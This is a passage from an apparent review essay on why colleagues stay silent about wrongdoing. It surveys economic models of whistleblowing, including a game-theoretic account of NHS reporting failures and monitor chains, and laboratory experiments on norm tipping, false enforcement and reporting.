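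Suppose he would earn 10 by working alone, 8 by working with her and behaving well, and 12 by working with her and getting away with misconduct. He would lose 6 if she reported him. He will work with her only if he thinks the chance that she will report him is less than one-third, and his initial estimate is 20%. If she reports him in the first period, he will conclude that she is conscientious and work alone in the second. She would get satisfaction worth 1 from reporting but lose 5 when he left. She therefore says nothing, even though she is conscientious, and he misbehaves because he expects her silence.

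The result changes if the wrongdoer needs his colleague as much as she needs him. He will then stay with her after a report, and he will behave better because he expects her to report him again. Even a reluctant colleague may report him to seem conscientious, so he does not misbehave in the first place. Muehlheusser and Roider find that silence can survive in this case only if the wrongdoer would take a report as a sign that his colleague is less likely to report in future, which they rule out as implausible.

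On this theory, silence should be most common where honest people depend on wrongdoers who could easily do without them. An example is a young doctor who relies on a senior one for referrals. Telling her that most of her colleagues would report him would not get her to report him if he could still stop sending her patients, but finding her another source of referrals might. People who are about to leave should also report more readily, as the conscientious colleague does in the second period. Muehlheusser and Roider contrast their explanation with an earlier one by Benoît and Dubra, in which good police officers want their union to defend every accused officer because they might one day be wrongly found guilty themselves.

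### When management needs colleagues to confirm a report

In the models so far, the authority acts on every report it receives. In *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, Ercole (2026) lets the authority decide whether to act. In this theoretical preprint, which has no data, Ercole seeks to explain why warnings in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) still fail after three decades of inquiries and reforms.

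An employee sees wrongdoing and decides whether to report it. If she does, each colleague forms a private impression of how serious it is, then supports her, stays silent or works against her. Management sees how many colleagues support the report and either validates it (accepts it as genuine and acts on it) or rejects it.

Validating a report takes management time and money, and Ercole assumes that a typical report is not credible enough to justify this without support. A report becomes more credible as more colleagues support it, and management validates it once the share of supporters reaches a level s*. The longer managers expect to stay, the less support they require, because the harm from a genuine problem would continue during their tenure. The threat of legal penalties also lowers s*, but only in proportion to the chance that a wrongful rejection will be exposed. A penalty of 100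 with a 1% chance of exposure adds only 1 to the expected cost of rejecting a report.

A colleague who supports the report gains if management validates it and loses if management rejects it, so she wants to know what the others will do. If the exact seriousness of the matter were common knowledge, there could be two equilibria, one in which the colleagues all support the report and one in which they all stay silent. Ercole avoids this by using a global game, a method that economists developed in the 1990s and applied to runs on currencies. In a global game, each player sees the situation with a small private error, which is enough to leave only one equilibrium.

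Some violations are so blatant that management will act even if no colleague supports the report, so anyone who sees one clearly is willing to support it. Suppose a colleague thinks a violation falls just short of blatant. Because everyone's impression differs slightly, she expects many of the others to think it is blatant and support the report, so she supports it too. A colleague with a slightly milder impression can then count on her support, and the same reasoning extends to less serious cases. At the other extreme are trivial matters, which management always dismisses and nobody supports. Similar reasoning then leads colleagues to keep quiet about somewhat more serious cases. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single level of severity, θ*, and colleagues support a report only if their impression of the violation's severity is above it.

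A colleague whose impression is exactly θ* cannot tell where she stands among the others. For all she knows, the share who think the matter more serious is as likely to be 10% as 50% or 90%. If management requires support from half the colleagues, she therefore sees an even chance that enough of them will give it, and if management requires three quarters, she sees a one-in-four chance. In general the chance is 1 − s*. Setting her expected gain from support equal to her expected loss gives the cutoff:

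θ* = (1/B)[k + φH + (s*/(1 − s*))D].

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| θ* | Severity above which colleagues support a report | To be found |
| B | Benefit, per unit of severity, of having supported a report that management validates | 10 |
| k | Direct cost of support, such as time and friction | 1 |
| φ | Share of the investigators' scrutiny that falls on a colleague who testifies | φH = 2 |
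| H | Harm to her if that scrutiny fell on her in full | φH = 2 |
| s* | Share of colleagues whose support management requires | 1/2 or 3/4 |
| D | How much better off she is for having kept quiet if management rejects the report | 3 |

D is the burden of giving support, plus the damage to her reputation from backing a failed report, plus any reward from management for staying out of it, minus the expected harm to her if the truth comes out later.

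If management needs half the colleagues, s*/(1 − s*) is 1 and the cutoff is (1 + 2 + 3)/10 = 0.6. At that severity, a colleague gains 3 if management validates the report and loses 3 if it does not, and she thinks both outcomes are equally likely. If management needs three quarters, s*/(1 − s*) is 3 and the cutoff is (1 + 2 + 9)/10 = 1.2. At that severity, she gains 9 if management validates the report, but she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that it will.

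A problem of severity 0.9 would therefore get support from nearly all the colleagues under the first management and almost none under the second. Managers who ask for more corroboration receive less of it, even though the colleagues and their knowledge are the same in both cases.

Without the private errors, the same numbers would make both support and silence possible at any severity between 0.3 and the level at which management would act unprompted. The single equilibrium therefore depends on people being slightly unsure what their colleagues have seen. Circulating the full log of the engineer's failed test might remove this uncertainty and make both outcomes possible again.

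### Testimony that exposes the witness

The first of the three mechanisms Ercole identifies is the term φH. A colleague who confirms a report has to give evidence, and investigators may then ask what she was doing at the time. If the problem was common practice on her ward, she has probably taken part in it or let it pass. She can avoid those questions by staying silent. Colleagues who believe the report therefore have a reason to withhold support, and managers who would rather not investigate can reject it without asking anyone to keep quiet.

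This resembles the position of the law-breakers in Acemoglu and Jackson's model, except that here exposure is one deterrent among several and does not rule out support, though it can still be decisive. If φH rose from 2 to 8 while management required support from only half the colleagues, the cutoff would rise from 0.6 to 1.2, the same increase as when management required three quarters.

### Colleagues who build a case against the reporter

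Some colleagues go beyond silence and file complaints about the reporter, submit incident reports that show her in a bad light, or testify against her in a performance review. Management can then reject her report by calling her unreliable, without addressing its content. Ercole calls this "elimination".

Such a campaign leaves signed documents, and if the original concern turns out to be genuine, the people who signed them face more harm than colleagues who merely said nothing. Suppose a colleague would gain 2 from joining the campaign, through management's approval or because attention moves away from her own work, but would lose 10 more than a silent colleague if the wrongdoing were exposed. If she sees at least a 20% chance of exposure, ignoring any delay, she does no better by joining than by staying silent, however sure she is that the campaign will succeed. Deterring silence this way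 would take a much greater threat, because it would have to outweigh everything she gains by keeping out of trouble, and silence leaves no document connecting her with the decision.

Ercole assumes that when colleagues plan a campaign together, a group above a certain size is sure to succeed, so its members have only later discovery to fear. If each member has an independent 10% chance of eventually disclosing the plan, a group of four has a 66% chance of staying undiscovered, but a group of ten has only a 35% chance. Conspirators therefore do best to recruit no more people than they need. Ercole cites a 2025 employment tribunal judgment that the chairman and three directors of the Countess of Chester Hospital had plotted to remove a chief executive who had raised concerns about the board. The small number fits the theory, but the plotters belonged to the leadership, and Ercole acknowledges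 that a model that separates managers from colleagues does not represent such a case properly.

### How the record decays as managers change

The last mechanism concerns the files that managers leave behind. When a manager rejects a report, she may record only that it was unsubstantiated. This could mean that somebody investigated carefully and found nothing, or that nobody investigated. The manager knows which, but her successor does not.

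The successor reasonably trusts the next report a little less. Suppose she starts out thinking the organisation is equally likely to have a good reporting culture, in which 80% of reports are genuine, or a poor one, in which 40% are. She also believes her predecessors investigated half of all reports. A report is recorded as unsubstantiated unless somebody investigated it and found it genuine, so she expects 60% of reports to be recorded that way in a good culture and 80% in a poor one. Each unsubstantiated entry therefore multiplies her odds of a good culture by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After five such entries, she puts the chance of a good culture at 19%, even if all five reports were genuine and nobody investigated any of them.

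Her lower trust raises s*, the share of colleagues she needs to hear from, and a higher s* raises how severe wrongdoing must be before colleagues will support a report. More reports fail, and her successor inherits a worse file. The decay is faster where people trust investigations more. If she believed that her predecessors had investigated 90% of reports, each entry would multiply the odds by only 0.44. Fabricated complaints in the file speed up the decay further because she cannot tell them from honest ones.

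This is a kind of hysteresis caused by the files, whereas in the threshold model it came from what staff expected of each other. A new manager can make the same mistakes as the old one because she has read his files. The decay would be slower if managers also learned how often their predecessors had rejected reports without investigating, but Ercole leaves this out.

### What protecting the reporter can and cannot do

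Much whistleblower law tries to reduce the punishment a reporter faces. In Ercole's model, an employee reports if she thinks the chance of validation is greater than (P + c)/(V + P), where P is the punishment if management rejects the report, c is the cost of making it and V is the benefit to her if management validates it. With V = 10, c = 1 and P = 9, the threshold is about 53%. If the law removes the punishment, the threshold falls to 10%.

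But P does not appear in the formula for θ*, because the law protects the reporter and not the colleagues who might confirm what she says. Suppose she puts the chance of validation at 30%, but her colleagues will not support her and management is certain to reject the report. She would have kept quiet without protection, so the law adds a report that management then rejects. Ercole concludes that organisations should judge a policy by how many validated investigations follow, since the number of concerns raised can increase without any of them leading to action.

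The argument holds only if the reporter misjudges her chances, as she does in this example, or values speaking up for its own sake. If she knew her report would be rejected, she would still lose c by reporting, so under the model's formula she would keep quiet even with full protection. If her chances were really 30%, protection would produce some additional validated reports. It might also discourage campaigns against her, because Ercole lists her outside protection among the factors colleagues weigh when judging whether a campaign will succeed. The model therefore supports the claim that protecting the reporter can be insufficient, but not that it never helps.

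Ercole proposes three measures aimed at the other people involved. The first is an amnesty for colleagues who voluntarily support a report, modelled on competition law, which spares members of a price-fixing cartel who cooperate with investigators. The amnesty removes φH, which lowers the cutoff by φH/B. In the example, the cutoff falls from 0.6 to 0.4 if management requires support from half the colleagues, and from 1.2 to 1.0 if it requires three quarters. Investigators could achieve part of the same effect by finding out whether a problem is widespread before asking for testimony, and by keeping a witness's evidence separate from any inquiry into her own conduct.

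The model includes no downside to the amnesty, although in practice it might protect people who had harmed patients. Managers might also treat support as weaker evidence once colleagues have less to lose by giving it, which would raise s* and offset some of the gain.

Ercole also wants each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or other services, to publish, under its own name, the outcome of every report and what later happened to the patients or service concerned. Readers could then see when management had dismissed a warning that proved correct. This would correct the misleading files and make exposure more likely, which would discourage campaigns against reporters and make managers more careful about rejecting reports. Anonymous national statistics would do neither, because nobody could connect them with a particular trust.

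Finally, organisations should investigate suspected plots against a reporter promptly and separately, without waiting for a decision on the original report. During any delay the harm continues, the file gets worse and the plotters can do the same to someone else. Ercole also argues that a confirmed plot is evidence in the reporter's favour, assuming that people are more likely to risk plotting against a genuine report than a false one. That assumption seems reasonable for senior staff with something to hide, but colleagues might also band together against someone they sincerely believe is making malicious accusations.

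The measures depend on each other because a report succeeds only if somebody makes it, enough colleagues support it and no campaign discredits it. If two of these conditions fail, a reform that fixes only one of them changes nothing. This could explain why a series of single reforms has achieved so little, but only if Ercole's assumptions about the NHS are right. Nobody has measured the quantities in the formula, and Ercole describes the comparisons with past scandals as plausibility checks.

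The model also treats management as one person, although a line manager and a board member may want different things. Colleagues differ only in their private impressions, and people settle each report in one round, so the model does not cover disputes that continue for years in the courts. It also leaves out loyalty and self-deception, which may lead colleagues to believe that a campaign against a reporter is justified.

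### Who checks the checkers

Investigating plots, publishing outcomes and granting amnesties all require honest people. In an extended abstract, *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (2016), the economist Bruno Strulovici asks whether rules can survive if nobody values honesty for its own sake. Enforcing a rule requires finding out who broke it, and the investigators may take bribes or be deceived.

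An organisation can appoint a second monitor to check the first. Strulovici models this as an endless chain in which each monitor checks the one before. He assumes that monitors care only about their own rewards, and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt bargain that benefits them both. Under these assumptions, rewards and punishments can guarantee honest monitoring only if their size is unlimited.

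In a rough example, a manager would pay up to 10 to keep a report buried, so the company offers an auditor 12 for exposing her. The auditor can now profit by inventing cases, and he can share the 12 with the second auditor who is supposed to check his work. The company must then offer the second auditor more than 12 for exposing an invented case, and the second auditor then has a reason to make false accusations too. Each additional level of auditing needs a larger reward than the one below.

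Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, considers facts that society can learn only through people with special access, such as police officers or technical experts. He assumes that these people have no ethical motive, produce information one after another and can easily manipulate it. If they cannot collude, whether society can still learn the truth depends on what he calls information attrition, a condition on how much evidence is available. This condition distinguishes scientific results, which others can reproduce, from the evidence a crime leaves behind.

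In the engineer's case, later investigators may or may not be able to collect new evidence. If the test can be repeated, the next person to run it may contradict an auditor who falsely reports that it passed. If the test destroyed the only prototype, or if she wants to report something her manager said in private, there will be little new evidence to collect. Honest witnesses and investigators matter most in cases like these. Companies could rely less on their honesty by keeping the materials needed to repeat a test.

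The theory's pessimistic results assume that everyone is purely self-interested, but most organisations employ some people who would tell the truth even if it harmed them. In the threshold model, these people matter because others follow them, while in Strulovici's model they matter even if nobody does, because a corrupt bargain needs both people to agree to it.

### Which results need self-fulfilling expectations

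| Model | Why a witness or monitor fails to report | Is this self-fulfilling? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Jackson, one period | She has broken the rule too | Yes, if the fine is low enough | A much higher fine, or an amnesty |
| Acemoglu and Jackson, looking only to the past | A strict new rule conflicts with older colleagues' habits | No; the habits people inherit determine the outcome | Tightening the rule gradually |
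| Muehlheusser and Roider, unequal teams | She needs the wrongdoer's cooperation | No; it depends on what he would infer from a report | Another source of help |
| Ercole | Support is risky and management requires too much of it | No; there is one equilibrium | Amnesty, better records, or managers who need less support |
| Strulovici, chain of monitors | The person checking her will share the gains | No; honest monitoring is not an equilibrium | People with ethical motives |

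Expectations still matter in Ercole's global game, even though it has a single equilibrium, because each colleague supports a report only if she thinks enough others will. Unlike the threshold model, the game does not allow two workplaces with the same rewards, records and managers to settle permanently into different patterns, one of support and one of silence. A lasting difference between two such workplaces would count against Ercole's account, although it would be hard to show that their managers and records were the same.

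The two models also differ about what happens when conditions improve. If a hospital restores its old managers, rules and files, Ercole's model predicts that colleagues will support the next serious report as they used to. In the threshold model, they may stay silent because they still expect each other to. Researchers could look for this difference after a change of leadership by giving the new managers, but not the staff, a full account of how their predecessors had handled each report. A rise in validated reports would suggest that misleading files had been part of the problem.

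Telling staff what their colleagues think could increase reporting even if only one equilibrium exists. Colleagues in Ercole's model predict each other correctly on average, so news about each other's intentions would not change what they do. Real colleagues, however, may be in pluralistic ignorance, which such an announcement could correct. An increase in reporting would show that mistaken beliefs had kept people quiet. To show that the workplace had moved from one stable pattern to another, researchers would also have to find that reporting stayed high after new staff arrived who had never heard the announcement.

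## Laboratory experiments on how norms tip

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and start many similar groups from the same point. This brings them closer to changing only what people expect of each other than a company can get, since it cannot hold its managers, rules and staff constant. In the best-known experiments on tipping, people choose colours, names or wines rather than whether to report wrongdoing, so the results apply to reporting only to the extent that the incentives are similar.

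### Groups stuck with a norm that nobody wants

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied 1,020 students at the University of California, San Diego, in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each period, a computer paired the students at random and each student chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so every group settled on it. The students' payoffs then switched one by one, at random, until everyone would earn more from green. Partners who chose different colours each paid a penalty that rose with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so the first students to try green paid the most.

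An office might be in this position if its staff used to settle problems informally, but the firm has grown and nearly everyone would now prefer formal reports. All the students knew how quickly preferences were switching, so if a group stayed with blue, pluralistic ignorance could not be the reason.

Let b be the extra amount a student earns from green once her payoffs have switched, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group choosing green. Suppose the penalty is p times the share choosing the other colour. If she chooses green, she meets a blue partner with probability 1 − q and pays p(1 − q), so she loses p(1 − q)² on average. If she chooses blue, she loses pq² on average. Green therefore costs her p(1 − 2q) more in penalties, and it is worth choosing once

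q ≥ 0.5 − 0.5(b/p).

This is the tipping point in Andreoni and colleagues' model, which is the same type as Granovetter's. Some students will switch earlier because they think their example will speed up the change. If a student believes her switch will bring the change forward by γ rounds, her threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)(b/p). If that is zero or less, she is willing to switch first.

A student whose γ is 2 goes first when b is 40% of p, because the tipping point is then 30% and her own threshold is below zero. When b is only 14% of p, the tipping point is 43% and she waits until 29% of the group have switched. Andreoni and colleagues estimated from their data that γ averages 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. On those figures, about 55% of students would go first when the tipping point is 30%, and about 1% when it is 43%. The model therefore predicts that nearly all groups will change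 if the tipping point is below 35%, and almost none if it is above. The 35% is the highest tipping point that groups in this game can usually reach without help, not the number of people needed to start a change.

| What the experimenters changed | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
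| Students chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences in period 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| A prize for four early adopters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' summary for VoxEU, reports ten changes among the twelve groups with a poll or public information, but the working paper reports nine.

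The model correctly predicted the result in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows, or 96%. In the other 30 groups, the tipping point stayed at 43%, so the payoffs alone should have kept them on blue, but 16 of them changed. Andreoni and colleagues attribute these changes to the interventions raising γ, by an estimated 345% for the poll and 258% for the public information. They estimated these increases from the behaviour they were trying to explain, so this is weaker support for the model than the 23 correct predictions. A manager who knew all the costs and benefits of reporting would still have to guess how much a poll would change expectations.

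The groups that chose their own penalties show how people can help to block a change they want. Students who still preferred blue set high penalties at the start. Students who preferred green then did the same to avoid the cost of a long transition, and those who had just paid a large penalty were especially likely to raise it. Employees who privately want more reporting might likewise discourage a colleague from speaking up because they expect the attempt to fail and cause trouble for everyone.

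Students could probably have worked out most of what the poll told them about preferences, since they knew how quickly payoffs were switching. But the result was common knowledge, which made it easier for them to coordinate a change of colour. Timing would matter if a company used a staff survey in the same way. The experimenters held the poll when they expected a clear majority to prefer green, and an earlier poll would have publicised support for blue.

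Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because students who tried green soon saw that hardly anyone had followed. Publishing the number of reports could have the same effect in an office where few people report. In the earlier example of 100 staff, publication helped only because forty people were already reporting without their colleagues' knowledge.

The prize produced early adopters in every group, but only half the groups changed, because it did not encourage the slightly more cautious people who had to follow. Most of those who started a change would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even when the change succeeded. They tended to be more willing than others to take risks and to differ from the crowd. A company that relies on awards for brave employees may likewise fail to encourage the second and third person to speak.

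Two features of the game make change easier than it would be in many offices. First, everybody eventually gained from the new norm, whereas wrongdoers gain from silence. Second, once most of a group had chosen green, anyone still choosing blue was penalised. Few organisations punish employees for failing to report, so people may keep quiet without penalty even after most of their colleagues have begun to speak.

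### The committed quarter

Students in San Diego had to start a change themselves, but in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) gave that job to people who would keep trying whatever happened. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. A computer repeatedly paired the members of each group at random and showed both partners a photograph of a face, and each typed a name for it. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, partners each earned 10 cents if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero.

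Players saw only what their current partner had typed, but every group soon agreed on a name. Players working for the experimenters then all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and never stopped. The others could not tell who these players were.

In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the ordinary players adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

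Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a quarter of a group could win over the rest, even though a player who wants to match her next partner should use the more common name. In the model, each player uses the name she has seen most often in her last twelve interactions, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. If 15% of her partners use the new name, the chance that she saw it in at least seven of those twelve interactions is about 0.07%. If 25% use it, the chance is about 1.4%, twenty times as high. A player who sees the new name that often switches to it, which makes other players more likely to switch. When there are too few confederates, the converts meet the old name again and go back to it before winning anyone else over. In the five groups where the minority failed, every convert eventually went back.

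The one-quarter figure therefore depends on how long people remember. In simulations by Centola and colleagues, a minority of a little over 10% is enough to change the norm when players remember only four interactions, but about 40% is needed when they remember a hundred. The figure also depends on players' preferences. A minority of less than 10% is enough if the new name is worth twice as much as the old one. If the old name is worth twice as much, a minority can still overturn it but has to be somewhat larger.

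Reporting a colleague differs from this game in ways that the simulations do not cover. In the game, a mismatch cost 10 cents and had no consequences after the session. The confederates did not mind losing the money, and nobody could punish them because nobody could identify them. In an office, the first people to report suffer the most, their colleagues often know who they are, and some of them will resign, give up or lose their jobs. If a quarter of the staff begin to report, that group may shrink before it influences anyone.

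The players also had about 45 rounds to learn from in an average trial. An employee may go years without seeing anything serious enough to report, and she often does not hear about it when a colleague reports something, so she may never see the equivalent of seven new names out of twelve.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Centola was more optimistic in *Tip the balance*, an article in the trade magazine Research Live, where he suggested that offices could eliminate sexism "if only a few more people join the cause". That may be true of some offices, but the experiment does not test it, because nobody in the naming game benefited from keeping the old name.

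A minority one person short of the tipping point converted almost no one, so a failed attempt was little guide to how close a group was to changing, as in the threshold model. Both experiments provide evidence of a tipping point, and Andreoni and colleagues found that their threshold model correctly predicted which of the ten naming groups would change.

### When others approve of one thing and do another

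Players in both games had a financial reason to match each other. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another, who has to accept the split. A dictator earns the same from a given split whatever other dictators do, so if she imitates them, she cannot be doing it to protect her earnings.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the right thing*, used this game to separate empirical expectations, about what other dictators did, from normative expectations, about what other dictators thought people ought to do. They led dictators to expect either fairness or selfishness on each. When the two conflicted, dictators' own choices followed what they expected others to do. Their beliefs about what others approved of made no significant difference after controlling for expected behaviour.

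This supports Bicchieri's claim that many people follow a norm only if others do. It also suggests that a company will achieve little by announcing that it values speaking up if staff can see that nobody speaks up. However, a result that is not statistically significant does not show that approval has no effect. An unfair dictator also had no workmates to face the next day, unlike a colleague who reports wrongdoing or covers it up.

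Approval can matter in other settings. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide the money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), in *Behaving as Expected*, varied what the players knew about the offers available to the proposer. This changed their beliefs about what the proposer ought to offer, and their behaviour changed accordingly. Proposers and responders largely agreed about which offers were fair. Approval may matter more here because a responder can punish an offer she thinks unfair, so a proposer who ignores her opinion may lose money. Similarly, a normative expectation about reporting might carry more weight with a manager who needs her staff's goodwill than with one who doesn't.

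### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

In Hans Christian Andersen's story, the citizens praise the emperor's nonexistent clothes because each fears looking stupid, and the pretence collapses when a child laughs. If pluralistic ignorance were the only cause of silence, the silence would be about as fragile, because one honest remark could reveal what everyone thinks. It would last much longer if people attacked whoever made that remark.

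*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) presents a computer model of how people come to enforce a norm they don't believe in. Each simulated person decides whether to comply with the norm and whether to enforce it by pressuring people who don't. A few sincerely believe in the norm. The others would prefer that nobody complied or enforced, but each does best to do both if everyone else does. They first comply to avoid trouble, then start enforcing because they worry that compliance alone will look insincere. Their enforcement adds to the pressure on everyone who has not yet joined in.

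In a hypothetical team of ten, one member sincerely believes that complaints should never leave the team. The other nine disagree but keep this to themselves. One of them will join in criticising people who complain after hearing one colleague do so, another after hearing two, and the remaining seven after hearing three. The believer's criticism brings in the first, the two of them bring in the second, and the three of them bring in everyone else. If the believer then leaves, each of the remaining nine still hears eight colleagues criticise people who complain, so all nine continue to enforce a norm that none of them supports.

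In the 2005 simulations, such cascades took off when people responded only to their immediate neighbours, because a few believers could dominate one neighbourhood and the norm could spread from there. They did not take off when everyone responded to the whole population. An organisation of small, closed teams might therefore be more prone to such cascades than one whose staff regularly talk to people in other departments.

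Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, tested whether people enforce norms they doubt. In return for $8 or course credit, 52 students tasted three non-alcoholic wines. Two were identical and the third contained vinegar. Each student first saw the ratings of four other tasters, simulated by computer, who all rated one of the identical wines far above the other. After the student had rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster rated the two identical wines equally. The student then graded the other tasters' ability. The experimenters told half the students that everyone would see these grades and the other half that the grades were anonymous.

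Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 agreed with the majority that one of the identical wines was better than the other. When their grades were public, these students graded the dissenter lower than the tasters who had agreed with the majority, but when their grades were anonymous, they graded the dissenter higher. If their agreement had been sincere, their grades would have been similar in both cases. Students who had not gone along with the majority favoured the dissenter either way.

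Willer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 76 students, using an essay that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. They attributed it to a Harvard professor. On a scale where an A counts as 4, students gave it an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 in public after four simulated readers had praised it. Those who had joined in the praise graded the dissenter about the same as the others in private, but lower in public.

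The samples are small, with only about 13 of the 27 conforming wine tasters in each of the public and anonymous grading groups. Participants also had little to lose, and the pressure did not always sway them. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the wine with vinegar in it, but the students disagreed. Willer and colleagues suggest that people may need some doubt about the facts before they will enforce a false opinion, unless the pressure is stronger.

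Reports of wrongdoing often involve such doubt. An employee who kept quiet about a missing test result could reassure her manager by criticising the colleague who reported it as careless or disloyal, even if she privately thinks the colleague was right. Such reassurance is another motive for the campaigns against reporters in Ercole's model. An organisation could look for this motive by comparing signed and anonymous assessments of someone who has reported a problem. If the anonymous ones are much kinder, part of the hostility is probably feigned.

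False enforcement works only if the audience believes it. In a third experiment, Willer and colleagues found that people who enforce a norm appear more sincere. But in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan point out that audiences are often alert to the possibility that someone is enforcing a norm to hide her own deviance, and they try to identify when such suspicions arise. Where people are suspicious, an attack on a reporter would do less to convince them that the group really approves of silence, though it would still harm the reporter.

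### Whether collapse is faster than recovery

None of these experiments took a group from a good norm into a collapse and back. In San Diego, preferences moved only from blue to green, and in the naming game neither name was better. The experiments therefore do not show whether reporting collapses faster than it recovers. They do support the idea of hysteresis, because all six groups were still choosing blue at the end of the baseline sessions, when the original reason for choosing it had disappeared. Andreoni and colleagues report that no more than a fifth of the groups' members ever tried green at the same time.

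The theory behind the San Diego experiment allows a good norm to be more robust than the bad one it replaces. If the tipping point for moving to green is 30%, a group that has moved will return to blue only if more than 70% of its members choose blue. Reporting would be similarly robust if each employee were better off in an office where everyone reported and were also penalised for keeping quiet there. But with the engineer's payoffs, she faces no penalty for silence and needs a 60% chance of support before she will report. Expectations of support that start at 70% need fall only slightly more than ten points to end reporting, but once they reach zero, they must rise by sixty points to restore it. Experimenters could test this by letting groups settle on reporting, penalising it for several rounds, removing the penalty, and counting how many rounds reporting takes to collapse and to recover.

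The studies seem to disagree about whether learning other people's opinions changes behaviour. A poll of preferences changed behaviour in five of six groups in San Diego, while Bicchieri and Xiao found that beliefs about approval had no significant effect when behaviour contradicted them. The difference may lie in what each person stood to gain. A student who preferred green would earn more by switching if the others switched too, and the poll gave her a reason to expect that they would. A dictator who learned that others approved of fairness still had to give up her own money to be fair. If this explanation is right, publishing a staff survey should help most where employees want to report and are afraid only of being alone, and much less where they are better off keeping quiet whatever their colleagues do.

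## Laboratory experiments on reporting wrongdoing

In a second group of experiments, players can cheat or break a rule for money, and witnesses can report them to an authority. This is closer to the engineer's situation than the experiments on choosing colours, names and wines, in which there was no wrongdoing to report. Most experiments in the second group vary what a witness gains or loses by reporting, but few let her choice depend on what another witness does.

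### Groups that choose their own members

In *Nobody likes a rat*, Reuben and Stephenson (2012) had 192 students play nine rounds in groups of three. In each round, each student drew a random number between 0 and 300, then stated a number and earned that many points. The other two members saw both numbers. If anyone had overstated, any member could report the group to an authority, which then fined everyone who had lied three times the amount they had overstated. Reporters earned nothing for reporting and lost points only if they had lied too. A dollar was worth 150 points, so the largest possible lie gained $2.

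Suppose a student draws 100 and states 300. She gains 200 if nobody reports her. If somebody does, the authority takes 600, which leaves her 400 worse off than if she had told the truth. Lying therefore pays on average only if the chance of a report is below one in three. If everyone cared only about money, nobody would report and everyone would state 300.

After the third and sixth rounds, the computer removed one member at random from each full group. In eight of the sixteen twelve-person "societies", it assigned the removed students to groups at random. In the other eight, the remaining members of each group voted on the removed students, and a student could join only if both members accepted her. Voters saw each student's average stated number, whether she had reported anyone, and whether the authority had punished her. A student whom no group accepted earned nothing for the next three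 rounds. Rejecting everyone also hurt the group, because the highest number its members could state fell from 300 to 225.

| | Random placement | Members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Students who overstated in a given round | 35% | 53% |
| Students who reported when they saw a lie | 32% | 17% |
| Students who never reported | 28% | 53% |
| Lies that the authority punished | 56% | 24% |
| Groups in which everyone lied every time, rounds 4 to 9 | None | About 20% |

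When placement was random, enough students reported to make lying unprofitable. If large and small lies had been equally likely to be reported, a lie worth 100 would have lost 68 on average with random placement and gained 28 with voting.

On average, 70% of voters rejected students who had reported someone, compared with 48% for students who had not. If the two voters in a group decided independently, a reporter had about a 9% chance of getting into that group, and a non-reporter 27%. Even students who had never lied rejected reporters more often than non-reporters. By contrast, only 30% of voters rejected students whose stated numbers averaged too high to be plausible, compared with 67% for the rest.

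Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest students may have expected to give in to temptation one day and preferred companions who would not report them, or that they may have disliked people who seemed to feel morally superior. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It also gave honest students little reason to want a reporter in their group, because other people's lies did not harm them. Engineers who would have to answer for a test failure that a colleague hid might be more welcoming to a reporter.

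The two kinds of society differed before anyone had voted. In the first three rounds, 52% of students overstated in societies that would later vote, compared with 34% in those that would not, although the rules for those rounds were identical. Reuben and Stephenson conclude that students expected the votes to let them lie more often. Of the experiment's results, this one looks most like a self-fulfilling expectation, but they did not ask students what they expected. Some may have lied early because they guessed that high earnings would make them look like desirable members.

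As more students lied, fewer could report without punishing themselves. The odds that a student would report were about a twentieth as high if she had overstated in that round. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, too, each new rule-breaker is one fewer potential witness. Honest students who saw a lie seemed about as willing to report it whether groups were formed by vote or at random, but the votes had separated many of them from the liars. When Reuben and Stephenson simulated randomly formed groups in which each student kept her own rate of lying, only 4% of groups were completely dishonest, instead of a fifth.

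The same sorting could happen in a company whose teams choose their own recruits and know who has reported in the past. Reuben and Stephenson advise caution about policies that reveal who reported, but a company can publish the number of reports without naming anyone.

### Money, approval and visible harm

The students who lied in that experiment had no power over the students who saw them. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) made the wrongdoer a manager whose offence also benefited the witness. The experiment had 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first solved problems together to build some loyalty. Six other people in each session played the public.

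The manager could double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law, but each member of the public would then lose 2 units, worth a dollar. Half of the fund went to him and a quarter to each employee. Before finding out what he had done, each employee said whether she would report him if he had broken the law. Reporting cost her 5 units and him 14, and the public got nothing back.

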